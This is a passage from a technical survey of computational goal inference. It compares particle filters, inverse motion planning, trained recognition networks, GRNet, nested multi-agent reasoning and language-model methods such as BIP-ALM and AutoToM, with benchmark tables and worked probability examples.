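| | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| | 50 | 4.73 | 0.203 | 0.055 |
| Proposals alone | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
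| | 50 | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

With 20 particles, open-ended SIPS was about 17 times faster than exact inference using the same search method. More particles made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average. With two particles, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a single run is unreliable even though many runs together look accurate.

An approximation can beat exact inference here because the researchers designed these scenarios by hand. Exact inference gives the correct posterior for the assumed prior and agent model, but the words weren't drawn from that prior. A particle filter with correct weights should approach the exact result as the number of particles grows, yet with breadth-first search it still scored 0.178 at 50 particles, compared with 0.153 for exact inference. The proposal is therefore probably still influencing the result by favoring words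 that continue the towers the agent has been building. That helped in these scenarios, but it could hurt if agents often built towers they didn't need.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that open-ended SIPS relies only on actions. Their cooking robot also uses what the person says, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. The answer to a question such as "Do you want red or white sauce?" can reveal the goal sooner than waiting for more actions.

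### Paths through continuous space

A person or a drone that moves freely can take infinitely many paths even to a single goal, so the observer has to sample paths as well as goals. Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues did this in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017), using a randomized path planner of the kind robots use. In one example, a simulated drone flies around an enclosure. If the enclosure is open at the bottom, the drone's goal is probably outside, because it could have flown straight in. If the bottom is blocked, the same path could plausibly lead to a goal inside.

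Their planner makes thousands of random choices on each run, so the observer can't calculate exactly how probable a given path is. In 2023, Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains*, faced a similar problem with a Boltzmann model of whole paths:

P(path | start, end) = exp(−α C(path)) / Z(start, end)

The cost C is higher for paths that are not smooth or that come too close to obstacles, and α plays the same role as β. Z is the sum of exp(−α C) over all paths between the two points. The observer can't ignore Z because it differs between endpoints. As in the corridor, a path is weaker evidence for a goal if the agent had an equally good alternative.

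Calculating Z exactly is impractical in continuous space, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate it with a particle filter over paths. This inner filter starts with rough candidate paths and repeatedly adjusts them with partly random steps that tend to lower their cost. Its weights give an unbiased estimate of Z, meaning one that is correct on average.

But dividing by an unbiased estimate does not give an unbiased probability. If Z is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the estimate averages 1, but its reciprocal averages 1.33. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore assume that the agent chooses a path by running the inner filter. They can then compute unbiased estimates of the probability that this procedure produces a particular path.

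### Why unbiased estimates are enough

Suppose goals A and B have equal priors, and the true likelihood of the observations is 0.2 under A and 0.1 under B. The posterior for A should then be 0.67. If the estimates for A are 0.1 and 0.3 equally often, a single particle per goal gives a posterior of either 0.5 or 0.75. With hundreds of particles per goal, the errors average out and the posterior approaches 0.67. If the estimate for A were always 0.1, the posterior would stay at 0.5 no matter how many particles the observer used.

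*Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022) shows how to construct such estimates for importance sampling and particle filters. *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (2009) uses the same property in Markov chain Monte Carlo. The extra noise still increases the variance of the weights, which Lew and colleagues prove is the sum of one part from the mismatch between proposal and target and another from errors in the inner estimate. An observer who uses less computation on the inner filter may therefore need more particles in the outer one.

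### Results on simulated paths

The outer filter of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 600 particles, each consisting of a goal and a complete path. When a new observation arrived, the filter moved each path's current position close to the observation, updated the particle's weight, and adjusted the rest of the path. Each scene had only three goals, so there were about 200 particles per goal, and the difficulty was covering the different routes.

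They tested the method on 45 simulated paths in five two-dimensional scenes. One baseline favored the goal closest to the agent. The other, a Laplace approximation, modeled the paths to each goal as variations on the lowest-cost path. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Giving each of the three goals a probability of one third scores 0.67.

| Share of the path observed | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
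|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true goal: closest goal | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the true goal: Laplace | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Probability of the true goal: particle filter | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Brier score: closest goal | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Brier score: Laplace | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Brier score: particle filter | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

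At every point along the path, the Laplace approximation gave the true goal at least as high a probability as the particle filter did. But early on it also gave high probabilities to wrong goals, and after a fifth of the path its Brier score was no better than if it had given every goal equal probability. The particle filter spread its probability more evenly across goals and had better Brier scores until a third of the way along. By halfway, the Laplace approximation did better on both measures.

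Part of the difference may come from noise in the observations, which the Laplace baseline ignored. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no running times, and they list both speed and accuracy among the things to improve. They also assumed that the agent keeps one goal throughout. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) instead lets the agent switch goals.

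## Neural networks that guess the goal from behavior

The proposal in open-ended SIPS completes towers of letters, using rules that researchers had to write by hand for that one task. A recognition network instead learns a proposal from examples. This neural network takes observed behavior as input and outputs a probability for each goal. Training can take days, but each guess afterwards takes a fraction of a second. Researchers call this amortization because the computation used in training is spread over all later inferences.

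### Training on simulated agents

The examples come from a planner, so nobody has to record real agents and ask them what they wanted. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a goal from the prior. If the network has to work in many environments, draw an environment too.
2. Run the planner for that goal and let a simulated agent act on the result.
3. Feed the behavior to the network and read off q(g | actions), the probability it gives to the goal from step 1.
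4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce −log q(g | actions).

The quantity in step 4 is the loss. It is 0 if the network gives the true goal a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Each training example has only one correct goal, yet the network learns to output the whole goal posterior. In the open corridor, the posterior for A after one step to the left is 0.881, so of every 1,000 simulated agents that start with that step, about 881 have A as their goal and about 119 have B. The network receives the same input for all of them, so it must give the same output. Its average loss is 0.458 if it gives A a probability of 0.7 and 0.557 if it gives 0.99. The loss is lowest, at 0.365, when the probability is 0.881.

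For any observed behavior, the average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ P(g | actions) log q(g | actions) = D + H

D is again the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here from the exact posterior to the network's output, so it measures how far the network is from exact inference. H is the entropy of the posterior, −Σ P(g | actions) log P(g | actions), which measures the uncertainty left after exact inference. In the corridor, H is 0.365, and D is 0.093 for the network that outputs 0.7. Training can't change H, so reducing the average loss means reducing the average D. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) derives this result for any model that a computer program can simulate.

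Importance sampling needs about e^D samples, according to Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. Training lowers D, so it also reduces the number of goals an observer has to draw from the network.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and this direction is convenient because averaging over simulated agents requires only samples. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) explains that such models are easy to sample from but difficult to score. If P and q were swapped, the observer would have to score each goal sampled from the network, which means computing likelihoods with a planner during training.

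The training loss is averaged only over behavior that the simulator produces. A behavior that appears once in a million episodes hardly affects the loss, so the network may guess the goal behind it poorly. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), a statistics paper, warns that a network of this kind is valid only for data its training simulator could have generated.

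### When training pays for itself

Suppose the network needs M training examples, each example takes one planner run of cost c, and fitting the network costs F. Exact inference over G goals then costs Gc per query, and a query to the trained network costs ε. The two methods have used the same computation after N queries, where

Mc + F + Nε = NGc, so N = (Mc + F) / (Gc − ε)

If planning accounts for nearly all the computation, N is roughly M/G. On the grid with 20 two-state objects, one planner run takes 50 seconds and exact inference over 20 goals takes 17 minutes. With 55,000 training examples, each on its own map, the planner runs for 32 days before the network is ready, and training saves computation overall only after the network has been used on 2,750 maps. With 800 goals and the same number of examples, that threshold would fall to 69 maps, although a network that has to distinguish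 800 goals may need more examples.

This count assumes that every query comes from a new map. On a single map, value iteration needs one run per goal, and later queries look up the stored values. Simulating the training examples would take the same 20 runs, so the network would not reduce the amount of planning. Amortization helps when the environment keeps changing, or when the planner has to search again from every new state.

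In other fields, the number of datasets needed before training a network saves computation varies widely. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) gives a range from five or fewer to dozens. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which infers properties of graphs, reports 38 minutes for training a network and 33 minutes for running Markov chain Monte Carlo on 500 graphs, so training saves time only after almost 600 graphs. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) studies pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. Its network needed about 300,000 simulations, comparable to the number Markov chain Monte Carlo needs for a single pair, so the network saves computation from the second pair onward.

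### Final answers and proposals

An observer can take the network's output as the answer, or use the network to propose goals and a planner to compute the likelihood of each. Suppose a badly trained network gives A a probability of only 0.3 after the step to the left, when the correct value is 0.881. This error matters much less if the network only proposes goals, because ten draws include both goals 97% of the time, and the planner's likelihoods then give exactly 0.881.

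The correction requires extra planner runs, but it gives the observer some protection against the network's mistakes. If the planner has to evaluate K goals per query, training saves as much computation as it used after about M/(G − K) queries instead of M/G. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) notes that amortized inference lacks the diagnostics and guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and combines the two with importance sampling.

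Weighting can't correct mistakes in the simulator. Le and colleagues used their method to read Captchas, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. They wrote programs that draw Captchas, trained networks on about 16 million simulated examples and used the networks as proposals. Reading one Captcha took less than 100 milliseconds, compared with minutes for a method that starts from scratch each time. The networks recognized between 91% and 99.9% of simulated Captchas, depending on the style, but initially fewer than 10% of real ones. After Le and colleagues adjusted the assumed font sizes and image noise, the networks recognized 81% of Captchas from Wikipedia and 42% of those from Facebook.

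The importance weights depend on the assumed planner, so if real agents plan differently, both the weights and the network's guesses about the agents' goals will be wrong.

### A network for each level of reasoning

Proposals are especially useful when agents reason about each other. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, distinguish levels of reasoning. A level-0 agent pursues its goal without considering what others think. A level-1 agent infers a level-0 agent's goal and takes it into account. To infer a level-1 agent's goal, a level-2 observer has to work out what that agent has inferred so far. Exact inference at one level requires exact inference at the level below, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels.

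Jha and colleagues train recognition networks in order, starting with the lowest level. The first network infers the state of the world for agents that can't see all of it, and every level shares this network. The next learns to infer the goals of simulated level-0 agents, and another does the same for simulated level-1 agents. Simulating a level-1 agent means running that agent's inferences, and the already trained networks can speed these up.

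At each level, the networks propose particles, each of which combines a state of the world with the other agent's goal and beliefs. The beliefs are themselves a set of weighted particles from the level below. A planner then computes the probability of the other agent's actions given that goal and those beliefs. The particle's importance weight is this probability multiplied by the probability of the proposed states, divided by the probability that the networks would propose those states and that goal.

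An ordinary particle filter would keep these particles and update their weights after each action. Jha and colleagues instead draw a new set at every step and weight it using everything observed so far. They found that this works better, because the networks' proposals improve greatly as more of the behavior becomes visible. Suppose a network gives the true goal a probability of 0.05 after two steps and 0.5 after ten. Six draws would then include the true goal 26% of the time at step two and 98% of the time at step ten. A filter that only updated the weights of the early draws would usually lack the true goal.

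The drawback of drawing a new set each time is extra planning. Over 30 steps, the observer must compute 465 action likelihoods per particle instead of 30, unless it can reuse some of them.

### Helping or hindering on a building site

In Construction, the first test environment, two agents move around a 20 by 20 grid with ten blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, which gives her 45 possible goals. Bob wants to help or hinder her, but has to infer which blocks she wants. After every step, the observer judges whether Bob is trying to help or hinder. Earlier models of helping and hindering had two to four hypotheses, while this one has 45 × 2 = 90.

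The network proposes goals for Alice, and the observer considers both of Bob's possible goals. Across 100 simulated episodes, accuracy with six particles was comparable to exact inference with all 90. Accuracy was much lower when Jha and colleagues replaced the network with uniform draws. A version of ToMnet that they trained to output Bob's goal directly also did poorly, with accuracy that rose more slowly during an episode and leveled off at a lower value.

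The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but this is nearly eight times the chance rate of 1 in 45. Jha and colleagues conclude that a proposal doesn't have to be very accurate as long as it is better than a uniform one.

The result also depends on the observer being scored only on Bob's goal. A wrong guess about Alice's goal can still lead to the right answer about Bob's. For example, if Alice wants the yellow block next to the teal one and Bob carries the yellow block away from her, he appears to be hindering her under any goal that involves yellow. An observer who had to name Alice's blocks would probably need more particles. Suppose six particles represent three guesses at Alice's goal, each paired with both of Bob's possible goals. If the network gives her true goal a probability of 0.17, all three guesses miss it 57% of the time.

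Using more than six particles hardly changed the accuracy, but it brought the probabilities closer to those of exact inference. In one episode, Bob picks up a block that Alice needs and could be about to deliver it or take it away. With ten particles, the method became less certain at that point, then more certain again once Bob's later moves showed that he was hindering her.

### Drivers at an intersection

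In the second environment, Driving, each simulated car's goal is to go straight, turn left or turn right at an intersection. Drivers can't see cars outside their field of view or behind buildings and other cars. They can accelerate, brake, steer left or right, or honk to warn somebody. The observer has to predict a car's next action, which may depend on what its driver thinks another driver has seen.

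With nine particles, the predictions were about as accurate as those of exact inference, which needed 72. In one episode, a green car wanted to turn left while a red car approached. The method inferred that the green car's driver believed the red car's driver hadn't noticed the green car, and correctly predicted a honk. ToMnet, which Jha and colleagues trained here to predict actions directly, never predicted a honk correctly. Its accuracy also fell sharply during an episode. The researchers attribute this to the cars getting closer together, so that drivers have to coordinate and nested reasoning matters more.

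Jha and colleagues trained all the networks on scenes with three attentive drivers, then tested them on two new kinds of scene, with 100 episodes of each. One kind had four cars, and the other had three drivers, one of whom ignored the other cars. Their method still did significantly better in both than ToMnet and the version with uniform proposals. With an inattentive driver, accuracy dropped slightly when the number of particles rose to a quarter of all hypotheses, although the probabilities came closer to those of exact inference. The extra hypotheses made the method less confident, which can make its single best prediction worse.

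These tests used agents that reasoned much as the method assumes. In Construction, exact inference over all the hypotheses generated both the training and the test behavior. In Driving, it also generated the drivers' behavior, except that networks replaced it at the lower levels in two of the three training sets. The results therefore show that the method approximates exact inference well, but they don't show how well it would predict people, which the inattentive driver tests only in a limited way.

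The reductions from 90 particles to 6 and from 72 to 9 also exclude the computation for training. Simulating one episode with Bob by exact inference requires repeatedly weighing 45 goals for Alice, which takes far more computation than the single planner run per example in the break-even formula. Generating training data with the lower networks, as in Driving, reduces this computation.

### Recognizing goals from the names of actions

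GRNet uses the network's output as its final answer. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a way to recognize goals without planning at query time. Its only inputs are the names of the observed actions, in order, and the list of candidate goals. It doesn't use a description of what the actions do or of the initial state, so it can't account for a changed map.

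GRNet feeds the actions to a recurrent network, which processes them one at a time and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every fact that could be part of a goal. A block-stacking domain with 22 blocks has 968 possible actions and 506 facts, such as "block C is on block B". GRNet adds up the scores of the facts in each goal and picks the goal with the highest total.

In an example from Chiari and colleagues, the agent picks up C, stacks it on B and picks up F. One candidate goal is F on C and C on B, and the other is G on H and H on F. The network gives "C on B" a score of 1.000, "F on C" 0.017, and the two facts of the other goal 0.000 and 0.003. The first goal therefore ranks higher, with a total of 1.017 against 0.003. These totals rank the goals but are not a posterior over them, and a goal with many facts can get a high total just because it has more scores to add.

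Because GRNet scores facts instead of goals, one network can handle any set of candidate goals in its domain, as long as training covered the facts and actions involved. Chiari and colleagues trained a network for each of six planning domains on 55,000 examples. To make these examples, they used the LPG planner to find up to four plans for each of many random problems, then kept 30% to 70% of the actions in each plan. The table compares GRNet's accuracy with that of the landmark method, whose answer counts as correct whenever the true goal is among its top-scoring goals.

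| Domain | Landmarks, 30% of actions | GRNet, 30% | Landmarks, 50% | GRNet, 50% | Landmarks, 70% | GRNet, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 38.9 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 69.4 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Depots | 45.9 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| Driverlog | 43.9 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Logistics | 50.1 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Satellite | 69.0 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
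| Zenotravel | 47.9 | 77.0 | 68.8 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 96.0 |

GRNet was more accurate in every case, and its advantage was generally largest when it was given few actions. A likely reason is that landmark scores count only the actions or facts that a goal requires, while a trained network can also learn from actions that are common but not required on the way to the goal.

The network's accuracy depends on the amount of training data. In Satellite, a network trained on 20% of the examples was right less than 40% of the time, even when given 70% of the actions. The landmark method scored 90.3% there without any training. With 60% of the examples, the network's accuracy rose above 60%, and doubling the full training set improved it only slightly more.

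GRNet took 0.06 seconds per query on average, and the landmark method took 1.16. If each training example took one second to produce, GRNet would need about 50,000 queries to recover the time spent producing the training data alone. It would need far fewer when compared with a method that runs a planner for every goal. Gusmão and colleagues report that Serina and others extended GRNet in 2025 to update its prediction as each new action arrives.

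### Habits of the planner in the training data

A planner that finds one plan per problem has to choose among equally good plans, and a network trained on those plans may learn the planner's bias. Suppose a trophy is two steps north and two steps east of an agent, and the planner always goes north first. In the training data, no agent that wants this trophy starts by going east. When a real agent does so, the network gives the trophy a probability close to zero. Even if the network only proposes goals for a planner to check, the trophy will rarely be among them, so the planner can rarely correct the mistake.

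Chiari and colleagues partly tested for this. Half of their test plans came from a different planner, LAMA, and GRNet's accuracy was very similar for both planners. This is somewhat reassuring, but both planners use heuristic search and neither guarantees the lowest-cost plan, so their plans may share some patterns.

*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that all existing benchmarks have planner bias. The researchers used SymK, a planner that can find many plans for the same problem, to generate five plans for each goal, and then hid some of the actions. Their new measure, the Version Coverage Score, is the share of these five plans for which a recognizer finds the right goal. In one block-stacking example with half the actions hidden, the landmark method found the goal for only one of the five.

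They tested only the landmark method, which does not learn from plans. The table shows its precision, the share of its selected goals that were correct. For this measure, a goal counts as recognized only if the method succeeds on enough of the five versions.

| Share of actions observed | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
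| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The decline from left to right, which Abdelwahed and colleagues see as evidence of planner bias, could occur without it, because any recognizer that sometimes makes mistakes would do worse under a stricter criterion. If it recognized each version independently with a probability of 0.8, it would recognize all five only 33% of the time. The comparison with the old benchmark doesn't settle whether there is bias either. With 10% of the actions, the method's accuracy was 85% on the old benchmark and between 76% and 89% on the new one, depending on how many of the five versions it had to get right.

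The results show that recognition from few actions depends heavily on which plan the agent follows and which of its actions the observer sees. A recognition network could be more sensitive to this than landmarks are, because it learns from particular plans. Running GRNet on the same five versions would test this directly. Training on several plans per goal, from more than one planner, should make the network less sensitive, but it requires more planning before the first query.

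### Language models without special training

A language model can guess goals without any training examples from the domain. In their 2026 experiments, Gusmão and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's frontier model at the time) and two smaller models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B. They gave each model a formal description of the available actions, the initial state, the candidate goals and some of the actions the agent took. They then asked for a probability for each goal, the most likely goal or goals, and an explanation, in that order. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contained no solved examples.

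The problems came from four planning domains: stacking blocks, a simple campus domain, deliveries by truck, and robots on a dock. There were 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with all the actions visible. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of problems where the goals the recognizer returned included the true one. Precision also accounts for how many goals it returned, so an answer that lists the true goal among four counts as a quarter.

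| Recognizer | Accuracy, 10% of actions | 50% | 100% | Precision, 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 63.7 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 54.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 32.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 23.9 |

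A model can achieve high accuracy by listing most of the candidate goals. In the campus domain, GPT-4o was 100% accurate given a tenth of the actions, but it returned an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals. GPT-OSS's 67.3% is more impressive because it returned an average of 4.9 goals out of 14.5, and a random selection of that many would contain the true goal only about a third of the time.

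GPT-4o was about as accurate with a tenth of the actions as with all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to use the observed actions as evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its probabilities. One explanation included the false claim that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about actions missing from the record but sometimes settled on one goal too early. Qwen often returned no usable answer, so its scores partly reflect formatting errors.

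The prompt may have caused some of the errors. It didn't tell the models that actions could be missing from a sequence, and Qwen sometimes rejected incomplete sequences as impossible. It also required the models to give probabilities before explaining them. GPT-OSS generated roughly ten times as much text per problem as GPT-4o, which suggests that it worked through the evidence before answering. This may explain much of its lead. Gusmão and colleagues propose testing prompts that ask for the reasoning first.

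None of the models was faster than the landmark method, which took about 3 seconds per problem. GPT-4o took about 10 seconds and GPT-5.4 about 16, while GPT-OSS took around two minutes on a local graphics card. The two commercial models cost one or two cents per problem. An observer who uses a language model does not have to train a network for each domain, but if each query takes longer than the method it replaces, the model will not save time over any number of queries.

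A language model could still reduce the planning needed by proposing candidate goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, a planner that considered only the goals GPT-OSS returned would evaluate about five instead of 14 or 15. However, the true goal would be missing in a third of the problems, so the observer would also need a way to add goals that the model left out.

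## Neural networks and language models in place of the planner

An observer can also keep the list of goals and Bayes' rule, and replace only the planner with a learned one. The learned planner takes a state and a goal and outputs the probability of each action, which is the opposite direction to a recognition network. For each goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, as with a Boltzmann policy.

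With 20 goals and 30 observed steps, inference with a learned planner takes 600 evaluations of the network. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, that is 0.6 seconds, compared with 17 minutes for value iteration on the grid with 20 two-state objects. A recognition network needs only one evaluation, but the prior from its training data is built into its output, whereas the observer can change the prior at any time with a learned planner.

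### A behavior model with the goal as an input

A learned planner is a behavior model that takes the goal as an input. It reproduces what agents with that goal did in its training data instead of searching for a route. It can account for a wall only if the training data included walls and the network receives the map.

Suppose a network has learned from agents in open corridors. With A as the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.881 to a step left, which is correct in those corridors. After somebody builds the wall in front of A and opens the side passage, the correct probability is 0.119, but the network still outputs 0.881. An observer using the network, with a posterior of 0.982 for A, therefore predicts a step left with probability 0.867, the same as before the change.

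The wrong likelihoods also distort the posterior. When the agent takes two steps to the right to reach the side passage, the network's likelihoods are higher for B at both steps, and the posterior for A falls from 0.982 to 0.5. With a full planner, it would stay at 0.982.

Training on many different maps can prevent this, as it did for ToMnet. Accuracy on a new map then depends on how closely the map resembles the training maps, and must be tested. A safer option is to use the network for inference in the environment where it was trained, and run a real planner on the new map for the one or two most probable goals.

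Small errors matter too, because the observer multiplies many likelihoods. If the network's likelihood is 10% too low at every step under the true goal but is correct under the other goals, the true goal's odds will be too low by a factor of about 8 after 20 steps.

### Value networks, policy networks and new goals

A value network takes a state, an action and a goal, and estimates Q, which the observer can put into the Boltzmann policy. A policy network outputs action probabilities directly. Actor-critic methods train both together by trial and error in a simulator. The value network (the critic) learns to estimate the cost of each action, and the policy network (the actor) learns to choose actions with low estimated costs.

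This training pushes the actor toward always choosing the best action, which is a problem for goal recognition. If the actor gives the best action a probability of 0.999, one wasted step makes a goal about 1,000 times less likely. The observer can avoid this by using the critic's estimates with a suitable β.

The computation needed to add a goal depends on what the network takes as input. If the observer has trained a separate actor and critic for each goal, a new goal requires another full training run. A goal-conditioned network takes the goal as an input, for instance as coordinates, so a new goal requires only one more evaluation per step, but the output is reliable only for goals similar to those in training. If all the training goals were in the left half of a grid, the training data included no routes that end in the right half.

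Metric learning lets the observer add a new goal using only one example path, which a planner can produce in a single run. A network converts each path into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for paths to the same goal and different for paths to different goals. The observer then compares the agent's path with an example path for each goal. But similarity scores are not action likelihoods, so the observer still needs a planner to predict the agent's next action.

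### Scoring actions with a language model

A language model can supply action likelihoods because it assigns a probability to any piece of text, including the description of an action. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such likelihoods in *MMToM-QA* to infer what people in a simulated apartment want and believe. Their method is called Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models (BIP-ALM).

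The person in each video is looking for an object, such as a plate, and can't see inside closed containers. Each question offers two hypotheses about the person's goal or belief. BIP-ALM chooses between them in four steps:

1. Convert the video and an accompanying text into a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a list of actions.
2. For each hypothesis, track where the person might still expect to find the object, crossing off places they have already checked.
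3. Give the language model the goal, the facts and the possible locations, and read off the probability it assigns to the observed action.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all the actions, take into account how plausible the belief is, and pick the hypothesis with the higher result.

In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate, then closes it without taking anything. Her goal is either the plate or a salmon. Her last two actions are 1.32 times as probable if she wants the salmon, so with equal priors the posterior for salmon is 0.57. A planner would probably treat closing the oven as stronger evidence. If Karen wanted the plate, closing the oven would waste two actions, because she would have to open it again. With β = 1, that makes closing it about one-seventh as probable as taking the plate.

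A ratio of 1.32 is still enough to get the question right, because the correct hypothesis only has to score higher than the other one. Accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show whether the probabilities are correct.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion), on 20,000 examples from 1,000 simulated episodes. The fine-tuning took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. A planner had generated the behavior in these episodes, so the method moves planning from inference to training. If one episode takes as much planning as evaluating one hypothesis, the method saves computation overall after about 500 two-option questions, not counting the fine-tuning.

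The benchmark has 600 questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers when both the video and the text were available:

| Method | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 80.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
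| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, not fine-tuned | 79.7 | 51.0 | 65.3 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, not fine-tuned | 66.0 | 53.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4V, answering directly | 55.3 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

Without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM was hardly better than guessing on questions about goals. General knowledge about households was not enough, and most of the accuracy on these questions came from fine-tuning on the planner's examples. Fine-tuning helped most on questions like the one about Karen, where it raised LLaMA 2's accuracy from 29.3% to 72.0%.

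The planner also helped determine the correct answers. When Jin and colleagues generated the questions, they used a model with access to that planner to rule out hypotheses that didn't fit the person's actions. A language model trained on the same planner's behavior therefore has an advantage.

A second test reduces this concern. Three people controlled the simulated person in two apartments that were not in the training data, which gave 120 new questions. BIP-ALM answered 77.0% correctly with LLaMA 2 and 76.6% with GPT-J, about the same as before. The language model received the contents of the new apartments as facts, much as a planner receives a new map. But these facts include little about distances and directions, and Jin and colleagues list reasoning about a person's future path as a weakness of the method. The test shows that the method can handle objects in new places, but not whether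 it could predict a detour around a new wall.

### Letting the language model choose the hypotheses

BIP-ALM needs somebody to specify in advance that people have goals and beliefs about where objects are. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this to a language model too. Given a story and a question, the model selects the relevant hidden variables, proposes a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. A program then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

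AutoToM starts with a small set of variables and only the last time step, and adds more if the answer is too uncertain. It measures the usefulness of a set of variables as

U = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

where H is the entropy of the answer. It stops once U is at least −0.693, which is the value for an even split between two answers with no penalty for variables.

In one story, a florist sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts making a bouquet with them. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. With only her observation and belief as variables, the probability that she does is 0.50 and U is −0.733, so AutoToM adds her goal and takes her action into account. Making a bouquet with these roses makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh, so the probability rises to 0.97 and U to −0.195.

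This rule saves computation, but it measures confidence, not accuracy. Suppose an agent in the open corridor takes three steps to the right and then one to the left. The posterior probability of A is only 0.018 given all four steps, but 0.881 given the last step alone. With one hidden variable, that last step gives a U of −0.385, so AutoToM would stop there and answer A.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, AutoToM used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered 75.5% of Jin and colleagues' 600 questions correctly, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o on its own. That is close to the score of the fine-tuned BIP-ALM, although AutoToM had no training on such apartments. AutoToM did better on beliefs, at 88.7%, but worse on goals, at 62.3% compared with 73.3% for BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2.

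Each of these questions took about 31 calls to the language model and 14,400 tokens (words or parts of words). Using every time step took 117 calls and 57,200 tokens, and raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Averaged over five benchmarks, using every step lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to distracting information. With correct likelihoods, more evidence would not reduce accuracy on average, so the drop suggests that errors in the language model's estimates accumulate.

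AutoToM's main advantage is its range. It can interpret the story about florists and monkeys, which an ordinary planner couldn't because nobody has an environment model for it. Across the five benchmarks, AutoToM scored 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. All five consist of questions about a given story or video, so they measure how well it interprets behavior that has a short description. Zhang and colleagues note that its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which would be common on a map with many neighboring goals.

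### A diffusion model of paths to each goal

Language models work with descriptions of actions, which suits household tasks better than continuous movement. In *WoRD* (Waypoint Recognition with Diffusion), Anschel and Keren (2026) instead train a network on recorded paths. The goals are positions, such as the exits of a roundabout.

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. In training, the computer adds random noise to each recorded path in up to 100 small steps, until only noise is left. The network receives the noisy path and the coordinates of the goal, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new path, the model starts with random positions and repeatedly subtracts the predicted noise until they form a plausible path to the goal. In a second stage of training, the network also receives the first 30% to 90% of each path.

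Inference then works as follows:

1. For each candidate goal, start with random noise.
2. Remove the noise in 100 steps. At each step, also steer the path toward the positions where the observer has seen the agent.
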